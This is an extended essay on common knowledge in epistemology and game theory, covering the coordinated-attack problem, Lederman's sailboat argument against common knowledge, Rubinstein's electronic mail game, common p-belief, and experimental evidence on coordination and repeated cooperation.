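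According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lewis saw the levels as a chain of implications, not as steps in anyone's reasoning. Having a reason to believe something means only that a person could form that belief. Ann may form the first two beliefs in the chain and never think about the fifth. In *Inferring Lewisian Common Knowledge Using Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Cranefield, Srivathsan and Pitt turn Lewis's conditions into a practical technique for software agents to infer common knowledge from rules about each other's beliefs.

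Under the fixed-point definition, Ann needs to know only that she and Bob are in a situation where somebody is messy and both of them know they are in it. This is circular, but it is one thought rather than infinitely many.

So the main difficulty is whether anyone is ever in a position to know that one circular fact, not the number of levels. The other arguments against common knowledge would apply even to people who could reason without limit.

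### Two generals and a messenger

Ann and Bob are now generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy. If they attack together they win, but a general who attacks alone loses badly. They have not agreed on a plan, and they can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), the computer scientist Jim Gray formalised this problem in 1978, and it was the first problem about distributed systems to be proved unsolvable. Databases face it when two computers must either both record a transaction or both cancel it over a connection that may fail.

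Ann sends Bob an order to attack at dawn. If he gets it, he sends a confirmation. If she gets that, she confirms the confirmation, and so on until a messenger fails to arrive. We can prove by induction that, however many messages arrive, it never becomes common knowledge that Bob received the order.

- If no messages arrive, Bob hasn't received the order, so it can't be common knowledge that he has.
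- Suppose it isn't common knowledge when exactly n − 1 messages arrive. Now let n arrive. Whoever sent the nth message has had no reply, so as far as that general knows, the nth messenger never got through and only n − 1 messages arrived. But when something is common knowledge, everybody knows that it is. If it were common knowledge now, the sender would know this, and it would therefore have to be common knowledge in every situation the sender can't rule out. One of those is the situation in which n − 1 messages arrived, where we supposed that it wasn't.

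Two deliveries give the generals first-order mutual knowledge that Bob has the order. Each further delivery adds one level, so after ten they have ninth-order mutual knowledge.

Halpern and Moses proved that the generals can't attack without common knowledge if they insist on a plan that never sends one of them in alone. Under such a plan, whenever Ann attacks, Bob must also be attacking in every situation she can't tell from the real one, and the same holds with their roles reversed. So if both attack, a walk like the one from die roll to die roll only reaches situations in which both attack, which means that the attack is common knowledge. But with unreliable messengers, there is always a walk back to the situation in which no message arrived, where neither general attacks, so under such a plan they can never attack.

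*A computer scientist looks at game theory* restates for game theorists the conclusion that no mechanism can guarantee a coordinated attack. But people may not need a guarantee to attack. Suppose that each general values a joint victory at 1, attacking alone at −10 and staying in camp at 0, and that 99 per cent of messengers get through. Ann can send one order and attack whether or not she hears back, and Bob can attack if he receives it. Her expected payoff is 0.99 − 0.10 = 0.89, compared with 0 for staying in camp. They never have common knowledge of the attack, and Ann attacks alone one time in a hundred.

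### Nobody hears anything at the same moment

The problem would remain even if messengers were perfectly reliable. When a fact becomes common knowledge, everyone knows that it has, and nobody could have known this before then because it wasn't yet true. Everyone must therefore learn that the fact is common knowledge at exactly the same moment. Halpern and Moses noticed that any uncertainty about timing can make this impossible.

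Suppose Ann sends Bob a text message that is certain to arrive after either one or two seconds, and Bob can't tell when she sent it. She sends it at noon. By two seconds past noon, she knows that he has it. But he may have only just received it, and he can't rule out that it took one second, in which case Ann would need another second to be sure it had arrived. So she doesn't know that Bob knows that she knows he has it. A second later she does, but the same doubt remains at a higher level. After an hour they have thousands of levels of knowledge but still don't have common knowledge.

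In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2023) prove a more general version, in which people may send any number of messages back and forth. If both the message delays and the differences between people's clocks are uncertain, anything that isn't common knowledge at the start never becomes common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses point out that, because internet delays fluctuate, none of the new ideas in a video meeting are common knowledge when it ends. Two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of the deal either, because their brains take slightly different and uncertain times to register it.

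The cook's announcement fails to create common knowledge for the same reason. Ann and Bob can still wipe their faces, because two messy diners need only second-order knowledge, meaning that each knows the other knows what the cook said.

*Common knowledge revisited* calls this a paradox, because common knowledge seems necessary for everyday coordination but unattainable in practice. It says that resolving the paradox shows the importance of the modelling process. If a model counts time in whole seconds, all the diners may hear the cook in the same second, and then his announcement creates common knowledge. If it counts in milliseconds, they may hear him at different times, and then the announcement doesn't create common knowledge. But it would be strange if what people knew depended on how finely a theorist divided time.

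Gonczarowski and Moses prefer to change the definition so that nobody has to learn anything at the same moment. Under their definition, a message is common knowledge if Ann knows when she sends it that Bob will know when he receives it that Ann knew when she sent it, and so on. A note that takes a carrier pigeon seven or eight hours to deliver can be common knowledge in this sense if pigeons always arrive. They also prove a version of Aumann's theorem about agreeing to disagree, so the new definition keeps at least some of the old one's power.

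It also solves a version of the generals' problem. Suppose Ann learns around noon that conditions will be good at sundown. Her messenger is certain to reach Bob within two hours, and each army needs an hour to prepare. Ann can start preparing when the messenger leaves, and Bob can start when the messenger arrives. I think this is the right answer to the problem of timing, since the generals have no clear reason to care about learning things at the same instant. But the definition doesn't help if the messenger may never arrive, because it still requires Ann to know that Bob will get the message.

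### A mast that might look shorter

Lederman's argument doesn't involve messages. Two contestants on a game show, Roman and Columba, can see each other's faces and the middle of the stage. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with another boat chosen at random. If the new mast is taller and both contestants press their buttons, each wins $1,000. If it isn't taller, or if only one of them presses, anyone who pressed loses $100. Today the new mast is 300 cm tall.

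It is obviously taller than 100 cm, and this seems to be as open to both of them as anything could be. Lederman also makes Roman and Columba ideal reasoners, and has the hosts tell them so publicly, along with the relevant facts about human eyesight. He then assumes, for the sake of argument, that whatever is out in the open between ideal reasoners is common knowledge. If so, Roman and Columba have common knowledge of the following:

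1. **Logic.** Each of them draws every conclusion that the argument needs.
2. **No known illusion.** If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it really is that height.
3. **Ignorance of each other.** If the mast looks a certain height to one of them, then for all that person knows, it looks 3 per cent shorter to the other.

The figure in the third premise comes from the psychology of perception. Lederman supposes that when two objects differ in height by 3 per cent, people are right about which is taller 80 per cent of the time, roughly in line with experiments. People with that success rate don't know which object is taller, just as nobody knows that a biased coin will land heads on the next toss if it does so 80 per cent of the time.

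Suppose that the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. For all he knows, it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it does, then for all she knows, it looks 282 cm tall to him. Each step takes another 3 per cent off and adds another "for all she knows" or "for all he knows":

| Step | How tall the mast might look | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 cm | Roman |
| 1 | 291 cm | Columba |
| 2 | 282 cm | Roman |
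| 3 | 274 cm | Columba |
| 10 | 221 cm | Roman |
| 20 | 163 cm | Roman |
| 36 | 100.2 cm | Roman |
| 37 | 97.2 cm | Columba |

At the 37th step, the mast might look shorter than the toy's. By the second premise, it might then actually be shorter. So Roman and Columba don't have 38th-order mutual knowledge that the mast is taller than 100 cm, and so they don't have common knowledge of it. But that fact was out in the open, so being out in the open can't consist of being common knowledge.

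Roman may know perfectly well how the mast looks to him. The only thing he doesn't know is how it looks to Columba. The argument also doesn't depend much on the difference being 3 per cent. If it were a tenth of 1 per cent, the argument would still work, but it would take 1,099 steps.

Lederman extends the argument to other facts by changing several features at once. If the boat might look a little wider and more distorted at each step, it eventually looks like a piece of canvas hanging from a pole. The same argument applies to public announcements, because small differences in what people hear eventually turn spoken words into animal noises. Roman might also look a little greyer and lumpier to Columba at each step, until he looks like a rock, which knows nothing. At some order, then, the two of them lack mutual knowledge that Roman knows anything, so they have no common knowledge of any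 fact.

These extensions require people to have a lot of public information about the limits of perception, and Lederman accepts that they don't prove that ordinary people never have common knowledge. Still, it would be odd to defend common knowledge by saying that people have it only because they lack this information.

Lederman thinks the argument also defeats the usual approximations to common knowledge. It applies about as well to justified belief as to knowledge. It also works against the idea that people would have common knowledge if they could think for long enough, since Roman and Columba can do so and still lack it. Common p-belief, which requires only a high enough probability at each level, may survive one version of the argument, because someone can be confident of each of many claims without being confident of all of them together. Lederman replies that the formal results supporting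 common p-belief assume common certainty about things like the payoffs, which the argument about the mast rules out.

### Any doubt is too much

Another argument applies whatever the facts about messengers or eyesight. Suppose that knowing something means being certain of it. If the cook's announcement is common knowledge, then Ann knows that it is, so she must be certain that it is. If she thinks there is one chance in a million that Bob was daydreaming, she isn't certain, so the announcement isn't common knowledge. Anyone who has the slightest doubt about whether something is common knowledge can conclude that it is not. People are never completely certain that others were paying attention, so they never have common knowledge.

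The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on what "know" means. In the everyday sense, people know where their car is even though somebody might have stolen it. If Ann can know in this sense that Bob was listening, perhaps she can also know that the announcement is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly treats whether a group has common knowledge as dependent on context, just like whether a single person knows something.

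This reply works for the everyday notion, but game theorists can't always use it. Aumann's theorem about backward induction requires absolute certainty, and we have seen that even a small chance of tit-for-tat can sustain cooperation for most of a long game. For results like his, the argument from certainty seems to me the strongest, because it has the fewest premises.

### Answering Lederman

The most direct reply to Lederman denies his third premise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Daniel Immerman argues that people often know that certain appearances are impossible. Suppose Roman and Columba knew that somebody had stolen every boat with a mast between 100 and 300 cm. If a mast never looks more than 3 per cent taller or shorter than it is, a 100 cm mast looks between 97 and 103 cm tall, and a 300 cm mast looks between 291 and 309 cm. No mast would look 200 cm tall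 to anybody, so the chain can't get from 300 cm down to 100 cm.

Immerman thinks such gaps are common, and in games they do seem to be. Bob either cooperates or defects, and an experimenter can give him two buttons that nobody would confuse. But the gap would have to exist in every respect in which things can look or sound different, or Lederman could build his chain using a respect that has no gap. A gap would stop Lederman's argument, but it wouldn't by itself give Roman and Columba common knowledge. They would also need common knowledge of the gap, and they would have to learn about it by seeing or hearing something.

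The newest reply, Bozdag and Roy's *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity* (2025), accepts all of Lederman's premises but argues that the height of the mast is common knowledge in Lewis's sense, though not in the usual one. The mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, so he has reason to believe that it is. He can't rule out that it is a little shorter, but that doesn't give him a reason to believe that it is shorter, or that Columba has reason to believe it is shorter still. Repeating this step takes the heights they can't rule out below 100 cm, but at every step they still have reason to believe that the mast is 300 cm tall. Bozdag and Roy build a formal model in which both are true.

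This explains well why the mast seems so obviously out in the open. But Bozdag and Roy assume that seeing the stage together meets most of Lewis's conditions, and they don't claim that his notion of common knowledge can replace the usual one in game theory. If a theorem requires Ann to rule out a possibility, having good reason to disbelieve that possibility isn't enough for the theorem to apply to her.

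Dan Greco argues that we have strong reason to reject any theory of knowledge that implies nobody has common knowledge, because accepting it would mean giving up many explanations in the social sciences. Lederman replies that models with common knowledge have done badly in empirical tests, that they became popular because of their elegant results, and that the same behaviour has other explanations. Greco's argument is stronger for equilibrium among three or more players, where Aumann and Brandenburger's theorems need common knowledge.

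One could also accept that ordinary people lack common knowledge and still keep the models, by taking them to describe ideally rational people. Such people would have to know how things look to each other, or Lederman's argument would apply to them too. They would also have to be very unlike us in other ways. By Aumann's theorem, if they began with the same prior probabilities, they could never openly disagree about the probability of anything.

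It isn't obvious what we would learn from studying ideal people who have common knowledge. The philosopher Timothy Williamson has compared common knowledge to a frictionless plane, which is useful to physicists because very smooth planes behave almost as if they had no friction. But in some games, adding more levels of mutual knowledge never brings people's behaviour closer to what it would be with common knowledge. In those games, studying ideal people can show us at most how coordination could be possible, not how anyone actually coordinates.

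### Is it any great loss?

Even if the sceptics are right that people lack common knowledge, people may have something like it. Lederman says that people have no approximation to common knowledge, but he uses "approximation" for states that would amount to common knowledge in ideal reasoners. On his figures, Roman and Columba may still have mutual knowledge of the height of the mast to order 36. That would be more than enough for most game-theoretic arguments that need only finitely many levels, such as backward induction over ten rounds. Lederman's argument could not settle whether real people ever think even that far.

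It also doesn't follow that people need common knowledge to act together. If Roman is sure that the mast is taller than the toy's mast, he should press his button as long as he thinks there is at least a 1-in-11 chance that Columba will press hers. Lederman points out that common knowledge of the payoffs, the height of the mast and each other's rationality wouldn't guarantee that he pressed, just as common knowledge didn't settle whether Ann and Bob would cooperate.

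Lederman's own explanation is that Roman relies on his past experience with people, just as someone can usually work an unfamiliar stove because they have used others. Roman knows that when everybody can see which actions would be best for everyone, people tend to do their part. He needs only for Columba and himself to glance at the mast and then at each other. Lederman offers this as one possible explanation, and says that choosing between it and its rivals would take a lot of empirical work.

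Lederman's account fits the sailboat example better than it fits repeated cooperation. In the choice between grim trigger and constant defection at δ = 3/4, both players do best if both use grim trigger, so by Lederman's reasoning Ann should expect Bob to use it. But Roman risks $100 to win $1,000. Cooperation is often a much worse bet, as it was in Dvorak and Fehrler's experiment, where most subjects who couldn't communicate defected in the first round.

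## Is nearly common knowledge enough for joint action?

Roman and Columba lacked common knowledge of the mast's height, but they could still have 36 levels of mutual knowledge. Even a large finite number of levels can affect behaviour very differently from infinitely many. In the electronic mail game, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1989, no finite number of levels has any effect. The game adds payoffs and probabilities to the problem of the two generals.

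### The electronic mail game

Suppose Ann and Bob must decide separately whether to go to the cinema, in a story adapted from de Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*. There is a good film on with probability 1/2, and only Ann can look this up. Anyone who goes when there is no good film loses 2. When there is one, Ann's payoffs are as follows (Bob's are the mirror image):

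| | Bob goes | Bob stays home |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann goes** | 1 | −2 |
| **Ann stays home** | 0 | 0 |

The payoffs come from *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge* (Lederman 2017), which uses a slightly simpler version than Rubinstein's. In the original, the players also gain by staying home together when there is no good film, and there is an odd extra equilibrium in which both always go out.

If there is a good film, Ann's computer automatically sends Bob's a message. His computer replies, hers replies back, and so on. Each message gets lost with probability ε, so sooner or later the exchange stops. Ann and Bob each see how many messages their own computer has sent, and then choose. Here ε is 1/10, so the computers send ten messages on average.

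Going is worthwhile for either of them only if the chance that the film is good and the other person is there is at least 2/3. They can reason upwards from the case with no messages.

1. If there is no good film, Ann stays home.
2. Suppose Bob's computer has received nothing. Either there is no good film, which had a probability of 1/2, or there is one and Ann's message got lost, which had a probability of 1/20. He therefore thinks it 10/11 likely that there is no good film, and he stays home.
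3. Suppose Ann knows there is a good film, but her computer has had no reply. Either her message got lost, with probability ε, or it arrived and Bob's reply got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that her own message got lost is therefore ε/(ε + (1 − ε)ε), or 1/(2 − ε). This is 10/19, or about 53 per cent. If it did get lost, Bob is staying home, by step 2. So the chance that he goes is at most 47 per cent, and Ann stays home too.
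4. Suppose Bob has received one message, but no answer to his reply. By the same calculation, there is a 53 per cent chance that his reply got lost, in which case Ann is staying home, by step 3. So he stays home.

The same step works for every number of messages, so neither of them ever goes. More reliable computers don't help, because the reply can get lost only if Ann's message arrived, which always makes her message the likelier one to have failed. If only one message in a thousand gets lost, the computers send a thousand on average, but the probability that hers was the one lost is 1/(2 − ε), which is still just above one half.

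Rubinstein found this as hard to believe as his readers did. *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game* (Takamiya and Tanaka, 2006) recounts that he asked what people would do if the number on their screen were 17. He thought they would surely take the risk if it was only slightly greater than the reward. If it were common knowledge that the film was good, going together would be an equilibrium.

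### A better measure of closeness

In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet published another way to measure how close people are to common knowledge. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone's doing so, and so on without end. Like common knowledge, common p-belief has a fixed-point definition. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. The good film is common p-belief when some p-evident event has happened, and everyone gives the good film a probability of at least p whenever that event happens.

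Monderer and Samet proved that this kind of closeness carries over to behaviour. Suppose a finite game has an equilibrium, when its payoffs are common knowledge, in which each player would lose by switching to anything else. Morris and Shin (1996) explain in *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* that this is still an equilibrium when the payoffs are common p-belief, for some p below 1. Oyama (2015) shows in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* that if the players are very likely to have such a belief, the full game has an equilibrium in which they very likely play the same way.

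The automatic messages never produce common p-belief in the good film for any p of 1/2 or more. Suppose they did in some situations, and consider the one with the fewest messages. One player's last message got through, but the reply didn't. That player thinks it more likely that the message itself was lost. In that case there were fewer messages, so by assumption the players have no common p-belief. The player therefore gives a probability below 1/2 to the players having common p-belief, but the fixed-point definition requires at least p. If no message has arrived, Bob has even more reason for doubt.

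Now suppose Ann's computer sends one message and nobody replies. If the message arrives, Bob is certain of the film, and Ann is 90 per cent sure that he is. The event "the message arrived" is therefore 0.9-evident, and the film is common 0.9-belief.

| | One message, no replies | Automatic replies, 17 messages arrive |
|---|---|---|
| **Order of mutual knowledge of the film** | 1 | 17 |
| **Highest p for which it is common p-belief** | 0.90 | 0.47 |
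| **Belief needed to go** | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| **Can both go in equilibrium?** | Yes | No |

The order of mutual knowledge is a poor guide to whether people can act together, because it depends only on what they can rule out completely. If Ann sends Bob a single message and expects no reply, she can't rule out that he never got it, but she has no reason to think so. When replies are automatic, silence is evidence that something went wrong, and the exchange always ends with somebody waiting for an answer.

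It also isn't enough for Ann to be confident of the film, confident that Bob is confident of it, confident that he is confident that she is, and so on along a single chain. Each of these beliefs may be likely to be true even when they are unlikely to all be true together. Morris (1999), in *Approximate common knowledge revisited*, constructs cases in which people almost always hold every belief in such a chain, with confidence as close to 1 as one likes, but never have common p-belief for any p above 1/2.

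Morris also shows that extra information can reduce common p-belief. If Ann never looked at her screen and Bob checked only whether anything had arrived, they would be back in the single-message case. An event is weak common p-belief if people would have common p-belief in it after ignoring some of their information. Weak common p-belief is enough for an approximate version of Aumann's theorem about agreeing to disagree. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (Pawlowitsch, Schrott and Toneian, 2026) extends such results to quantities that vary continuously. But weak common p-belief isn't enough to get Ann to the cinema, since she can't forget the missing reply when she decides whether to go.

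### Applying it to repeated cooperation

The choice between grim trigger and constant defection has the same structure as the cinema example. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally likely to play a supergame with δ = 3/4 or to meet for a single round. Ann finds out which, and if it is a supergame, the computers start exchanging messages. Grim trigger earns her 2 more than always defecting if there is a supergame and Bob also uses grim trigger, and 1 less in every other case. She should therefore use it if she gives the first case a probability of at least 1/3, which is the belief threshold for the running example.

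When Ann's first message goes unanswered, she still thinks there is a 47 per cent chance that Bob received it. This is more than the 1/3 she needs to cooperate, so if Bob plans to cooperate after one message, she will too. The unravelling never starts, even though the messages leave them no closer to common knowledge than before.

At δ = 0.6, grim trigger gains Ann only 0.5 when it succeeds, so she must be at least 2/3 sure that the other player will also play it. Cooperation would still be an equilibrium if the supergame were common knowledge, but with automatic messages both players defect no matter how many messages arrive. At δ = 2/3, the threshold falls to 1/2 and grim trigger becomes risk dominant. When δ is higher than that, cooperation can survive if the messages are reliable enough.

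Thresholds below one half are helpful in general. Morris and Shin report a theorem by Atsushi Kajii and Morris about players with a common prior. If an event has probability 1 − η and p is below 1/2, then the event is common p-belief with a probability of at least

1 − η(1 − p)/(1 − 2p).

Suppose Ann and Bob each know privately whether they have an overriding reason to defect, and there is a 95 per cent chance that neither has one. At δ = 3/4, p is 1/3, so at least 90 per cent of the time it is common 1/3-belief that neither has such a reason. There is then an equilibrium in which both use grim trigger in all those cases, whatever messages they have or haven't exchanged. At δ = 0.7 the guarantee falls to 80 per cent, and at δ = 2/3 there is none.

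This makes cooperation much less fragile than the electronic mail game suggests, at least when the future matters enough. But Ann can't infer from it that Bob will cooperate, because it is still an equilibrium for both of them to always defect. Common p-belief about the game, like common knowledge of it, allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

### Where high probabilities aren't enough

Monderer and Samet's result also depends on the players having finitely many actions. Morris and Shin give an example with infinitely many. Ann and Bob meet every weekend somewhere along the main street of Ann's town. The street has an open-air bar at one end, which both prefer in dry weather, and a restaurant at the other, which both prefer in wet weather. Each chooses a spot and wants to be as close as possible to the other person. Ann can see the weather, and Bob has a forecast that is right 99 per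 cent of the time.

If Bob plans to go all the way to the end that suits his forecast, Ann does best to stop 1 per cent of the way short, in case his forecast is wrong. Bob's best reply is then to stop about 2 per cent short. Each further reply reduces the distance between the dry-weather spot and the wet-weather spot by 2 per cent, so in every equilibrium they meet at the same place whatever the weather. Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson proved that when people choose from a continuous range in this way, their convention can depend only on events that are common knowledge whenever they happen. Partners who must decide how much to contribute, rather than whether to, may face a similar problem.

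Uncertainty about timing can also prevent joint action, if acting alone even briefly brings a loss. Suppose Ann's message always arrives, but is equally likely to take no time or one second. Whoever acts alone for a second loses more than each gains from a second of acting together. If Bob plans to start some number of seconds after he receives the message, Ann wants to wait one second longer than that after sending it, to be sure that he has started. But Bob wants to wait as long after receiving the message as Ann waits after sending it. No pair of waiting times satisfies both, and Morris and Shin conclude that neither ever starts.

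### Would anyone communicate like this?

Morris and Shin call the automatic system "artificial and foolish", since a single message would serve the players better. In *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, Binmore and Samuelson (2001) let the players choose whether to send messages, and make messages costly. The game then has an equilibrium in which the players ignore messages, one in which a single message is enough, and others in which they exchange longer strings of messages. A test of evolutionary stability eliminates only the first.

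In each remaining equilibrium, the players go only if every message they expect has arrived. Whoever sends the last one takes the risk that it gets lost. In the cinema example, ignoring the small cost of the messages, the results when there is a good film are:

| Messages they expect | Chance that they meet | Ann's average payoff | Bob's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.70 | 0.90 |
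| 2 | 81% | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 17 | 17% | 0.13 | 0.17 |

Bob prefers a single message, and Ann prefers a confirmation. Neither would want seventeen messages, but if each expects the other to insist on seventeen, neither gains by acting after fewer.

De Jaegher argues that such long exchanges survive only because each message proves that the previous one arrived. In ordinary conversation, Bob can say "OK" without having heard what Ann said. Suppose Ann gets an unexpected "OK" from Bob. Sending it took some effort, which he would have no reason to make if he meant to stay home, so she should conclude that he wants to go. But if an unexpected message works as well as the prescribed one, the players have no reason to complete the long exchange. De Jaegher finds that, of these equilibria, only those with one message or with one message and a confirmation survive standard refinements of Nash equilibrium.

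This is a good explanation of why people don't confirm their confirmations for ever, but it applies less well when people can't choose how they learn things. Morris (2002), in *Faulty Communication*, finds that coordination still fails with more realistic timing, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once. He suggests that it may also fail when players decide strategically whether to communicate. In *Coordination, communication, and common knowledge* (2002), a retrospective on the game, he argues that such puzzles, however remote they seem, help to interpret evidence about how people coordinate under uncertainty.

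Morris has also suggested looking for a model of bounded rationality in which many levels of knowledge have the same effect as common knowledge. *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck 2002) takes up this suggestion by modeling players who skip some steps of the induction. The model has a good equilibrium whose payoffs change smoothly as messages become more reliable and don't suddenly collapse when the first message can fail. Tomasz Strzalecki reaches a related conclusion with players who reason to only a limited depth.

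### Giving up common knowledge of rationality

Lederman accepts the assumption that messages are automatic and rejects a different one. He imagines that the two generals exchange seventeen messages but never attack, and then have to explain to their queen that seventeen messages were not enough. He thinks it obvious that attacking could have been reasonable. A general could notice that he lacks common knowledge, work out exactly where the levels of knowledge stop, and still sensibly conclude that anyone who had received so many messages would attack. Attacking could therefore be reasonable even if people do not, as one might suggest, simply come to have common belief after five or six messages.

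In the cinema example, the induction requires Ann and Bob to have common certainty that they are both rational. Without it, Lederman shows, both can rationally go. His model has two possible types of each player, with ε again at 1/10:

- **Reckless Ann** goes once her computer has sent a message, even if she gets no reply. She expects to lose 0.58 by this, so she isn't rational.
- **Trusting Bob** thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Ann is reckless. Once he has received one message, he expects to gain 0.37 by going, so he goes.
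- **Cautious Ann** thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Bob is trusting, and otherwise takes him to be cautious. Once she has had one reply, she too expects to gain 0.37 by going.
- **Cautious Bob** is certain that Ann is cautious. Once he has received a second message, he knows that she has had a reply and will go, so he goes.

If the real Ann and Bob are both cautious, then both are rational and each is certain that the other is rational. They go together because Ann isn't certain that Bob is certain she is rational. Adding more types can extend their mutual certainty of rationality to any finite order, and they can still go after a finite number of messages.

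This resembles the effect of a small chance of tit-for-tat, but the probability must be larger. A 1-in-32 chance of tit-for-tat was enough to start cooperation over ten rounds. Here, at a threshold of 2/3, somebody in the chain must give a probability of at least 37 per cent to a reckless partner, or the first rational player to go will have no reason to. Nobody has to actually hold that belief. It may be only what Ann thinks Bob might think, or something still more remote.

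Takamiya and Tanaka reach a similar conclusion by counting levels of mutual knowledge. Rational players can coordinate only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs goes to a higher order than their mutual knowledge of each other's rationality. In some models this is also sufficient. So seventeen messages might be enough for players whose mutual knowledge of rationality stops at the tenth order, but not if it goes to the twentieth. As with backward induction, knowing more about each other's rationality can leave the players worse off.

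Many writers have treated Rubinstein's game as evidence that people need common knowledge to coordinate. Lederman points out that the mathematics shows only that players who have common knowledge of their rationality and of the rest of the background can't coordinate without common knowledge that they will. Since it is plainly reasonable to coordinate without common knowledge that everyone will, he rejects the assumption that players have common knowledge of both their rationality and all of the background. He compares assuming common knowledge of rationality to a physicist's assumption that objects have no size, which simplifies the calculations and often does no harm.

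The argument is a convincing diagnosis of the paradox, but it doesn't show that rationality is the assumption to drop. Lederman says that one could drop a different background assumption instead. His model also doesn't predict when people will go, since that depends on types and probabilities that he chose to make the point.

### What people do with shared knowledge

The induction describes beginners poorly. Lederman reports that first-time players of close relatives of the electronic mail game tend to take the risky action fairly often after only a few messages. Their choices don't show whether they miss the induction or see it but expect others not to follow it, and they might become more careful with experience.

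Thomas and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, varied what people knew about each other's knowledge more directly. They ran four experiments with 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*. In one version, participants decided whether a baker should make hot dog buns, which was a risk because it paid only if a butcher made hot dogs. They learned the day's hot dog price in one of four ways:

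- **Private knowledge.** A messenger told the baker the price, and the baker had no reason to think the butcher knew it.
- **Shared knowledge, in two versions.** The baker also learned that the butcher knew the price, or learned in addition that the butcher knew that the baker knew it.
- **Common knowledge.** A loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 per cent of participants took the risk with private knowledge, and just under half did with shared knowledge. The share was highest when a loudspeaker announcement gave them common knowledge. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people treat common knowledge as a distinct category that entitles them to coordinate.

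The large difference between private and shared knowledge doesn't need that explanation, because a baker who thinks the butcher hasn't heard the price has an ordinary reason not to expect hot dogs. The loudspeaker's extra effect is more interesting, because the baker with shared knowledge already knew that the butcher had heard. But an announcement also makes it easier to predict what the butcher will do. Lederman argues that the results show a sensitivity to public information in the everyday sense, and that the experiments don't distinguish this from common knowledge in the technical sense.

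Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels looked at a more natural source of doubt in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). In a global game, which Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced in 1993, each player gets a slightly inaccurate private signal of the payoffs. Morris and Shin note that such signals have the same implications as the automatic messages.

Suppose Ann and Bob each have a slightly inaccurate private estimate of δ in the running example. A player whose estimate is well below 1/2 defects. A player with the lowest estimate at which anyone would use grim trigger thinks the other's estimate is about equally likely to be lower or higher, so she thinks the chance that the other cooperates is at most about one half. That chance is high enough to justify cooperating only if δ is at least 2/3. When δ is between 1/2 and 2/3, they could cooperate if δ were common knowledge, but small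 errors in their private estimates make cooperation impossible.

Heinemann and colleagues had subjects decide whether to join a speculative attack, which succeeds only if enough people take part. In some sessions everyone saw the same information about the payoffs, and in others each subject got a private signal. In theory, common information allows several equilibria, while private signals lead to a single threshold at which subjects start to attack.

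They found only small differences between sessions with private signals and sessions with common information. In both, subjects followed thresholds, and where they would coordinate was about equally predictable. The thresholds were closer to the theoretical one with private signals, while common information moved subjects away from it towards the equilibrium with the highest payoff. *Sunspots in Global Games* reports that a 2007 experiment by Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter also found behaviour close to the theory's predictions.

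Common information made people somewhat bolder, but coordination did not collapse without it, and people who had it were not confused about which equilibrium to play. The subjects probably differed from the bakers because those with private signals could be confident that everyone else had seen something similar, whereas the baker with private knowledge had no such assurance about the butcher.

The newest experiments test what people infer instead of what they would do. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people keep track of a few layers of who knows what, and assume the remaining layers when everyone witnesses an event. In two studies, participants inferred that public events justified mutual understanding of any depth, but they sometimes extended this inference too far or confused one state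 of knowledge with another.

This fits Lewis's account well, since he required people to have reasons for the higher levels but not to think them through. It is weaker evidence that the levels affect behaviour. A person may agree that everyone knows that everyone knows, yet act only because public announcements usually lead people to act. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could tell bakers how often butchers had made hot dogs, keep that figure the same in every condition, and see whether the loudspeaker still made a difference.

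## How closely do people's choices in repeated games match equilibrium?

If players reach an equilibrium by forming expectations about each other, they should cooperate more when the game gives them more reason to, each should choose the best strategy given what they expect, and their expectations should be correct. In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people with some experience do cooperate more when they have more reason to, and most people choose the best strategy given what they expect. Expectations are about right on average but vary a great deal from one person to another.

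### Do people respond to incentives?

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled the raw data from 15 papers on prisoner's dilemmas in which subjects could see their partner's moves and the supergame either ended at random or lasted a single round. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects in 32 treatments, each with its own combination of δ, g and l. Every subject played with a series of partners, in most treatments for ten supergames or more.

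This experience matters. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan gave subjects just one supergame per treatment. First-round cooperation rose only from 19 to 36 per cent as δ went from about 0.1 to about 0.9, and for years economists doubted that the prospect of future rounds had much effect. Dal Bó and Fréchette used the newer data to estimate how often people would cooperate in the first round with the same payoffs, for which g and l are both 1/2:

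| | δ = 0.105 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First supergame** | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| **Seventh supergame** | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| **Fifteenth supergame** | 20% | 50% | 81% |

With these payoffs, cooperation is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3. Beginners hardly respond to δ. By the fifteenth supergame, they have mostly stopped cooperating when δ is below 1/3, and most of them cooperate when δ is high.

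The middle column is harder for the theory to explain, because half the subjects defect even though cooperation is an equilibrium. Across treatments, 49 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round of the seventh supergame when cooperation was possible in equilibrium, compared with 14 per cent when it was not. The assumption, often made by applied economists, that players will coordinate on the best available equilibrium therefore predicts people's choices poorly.

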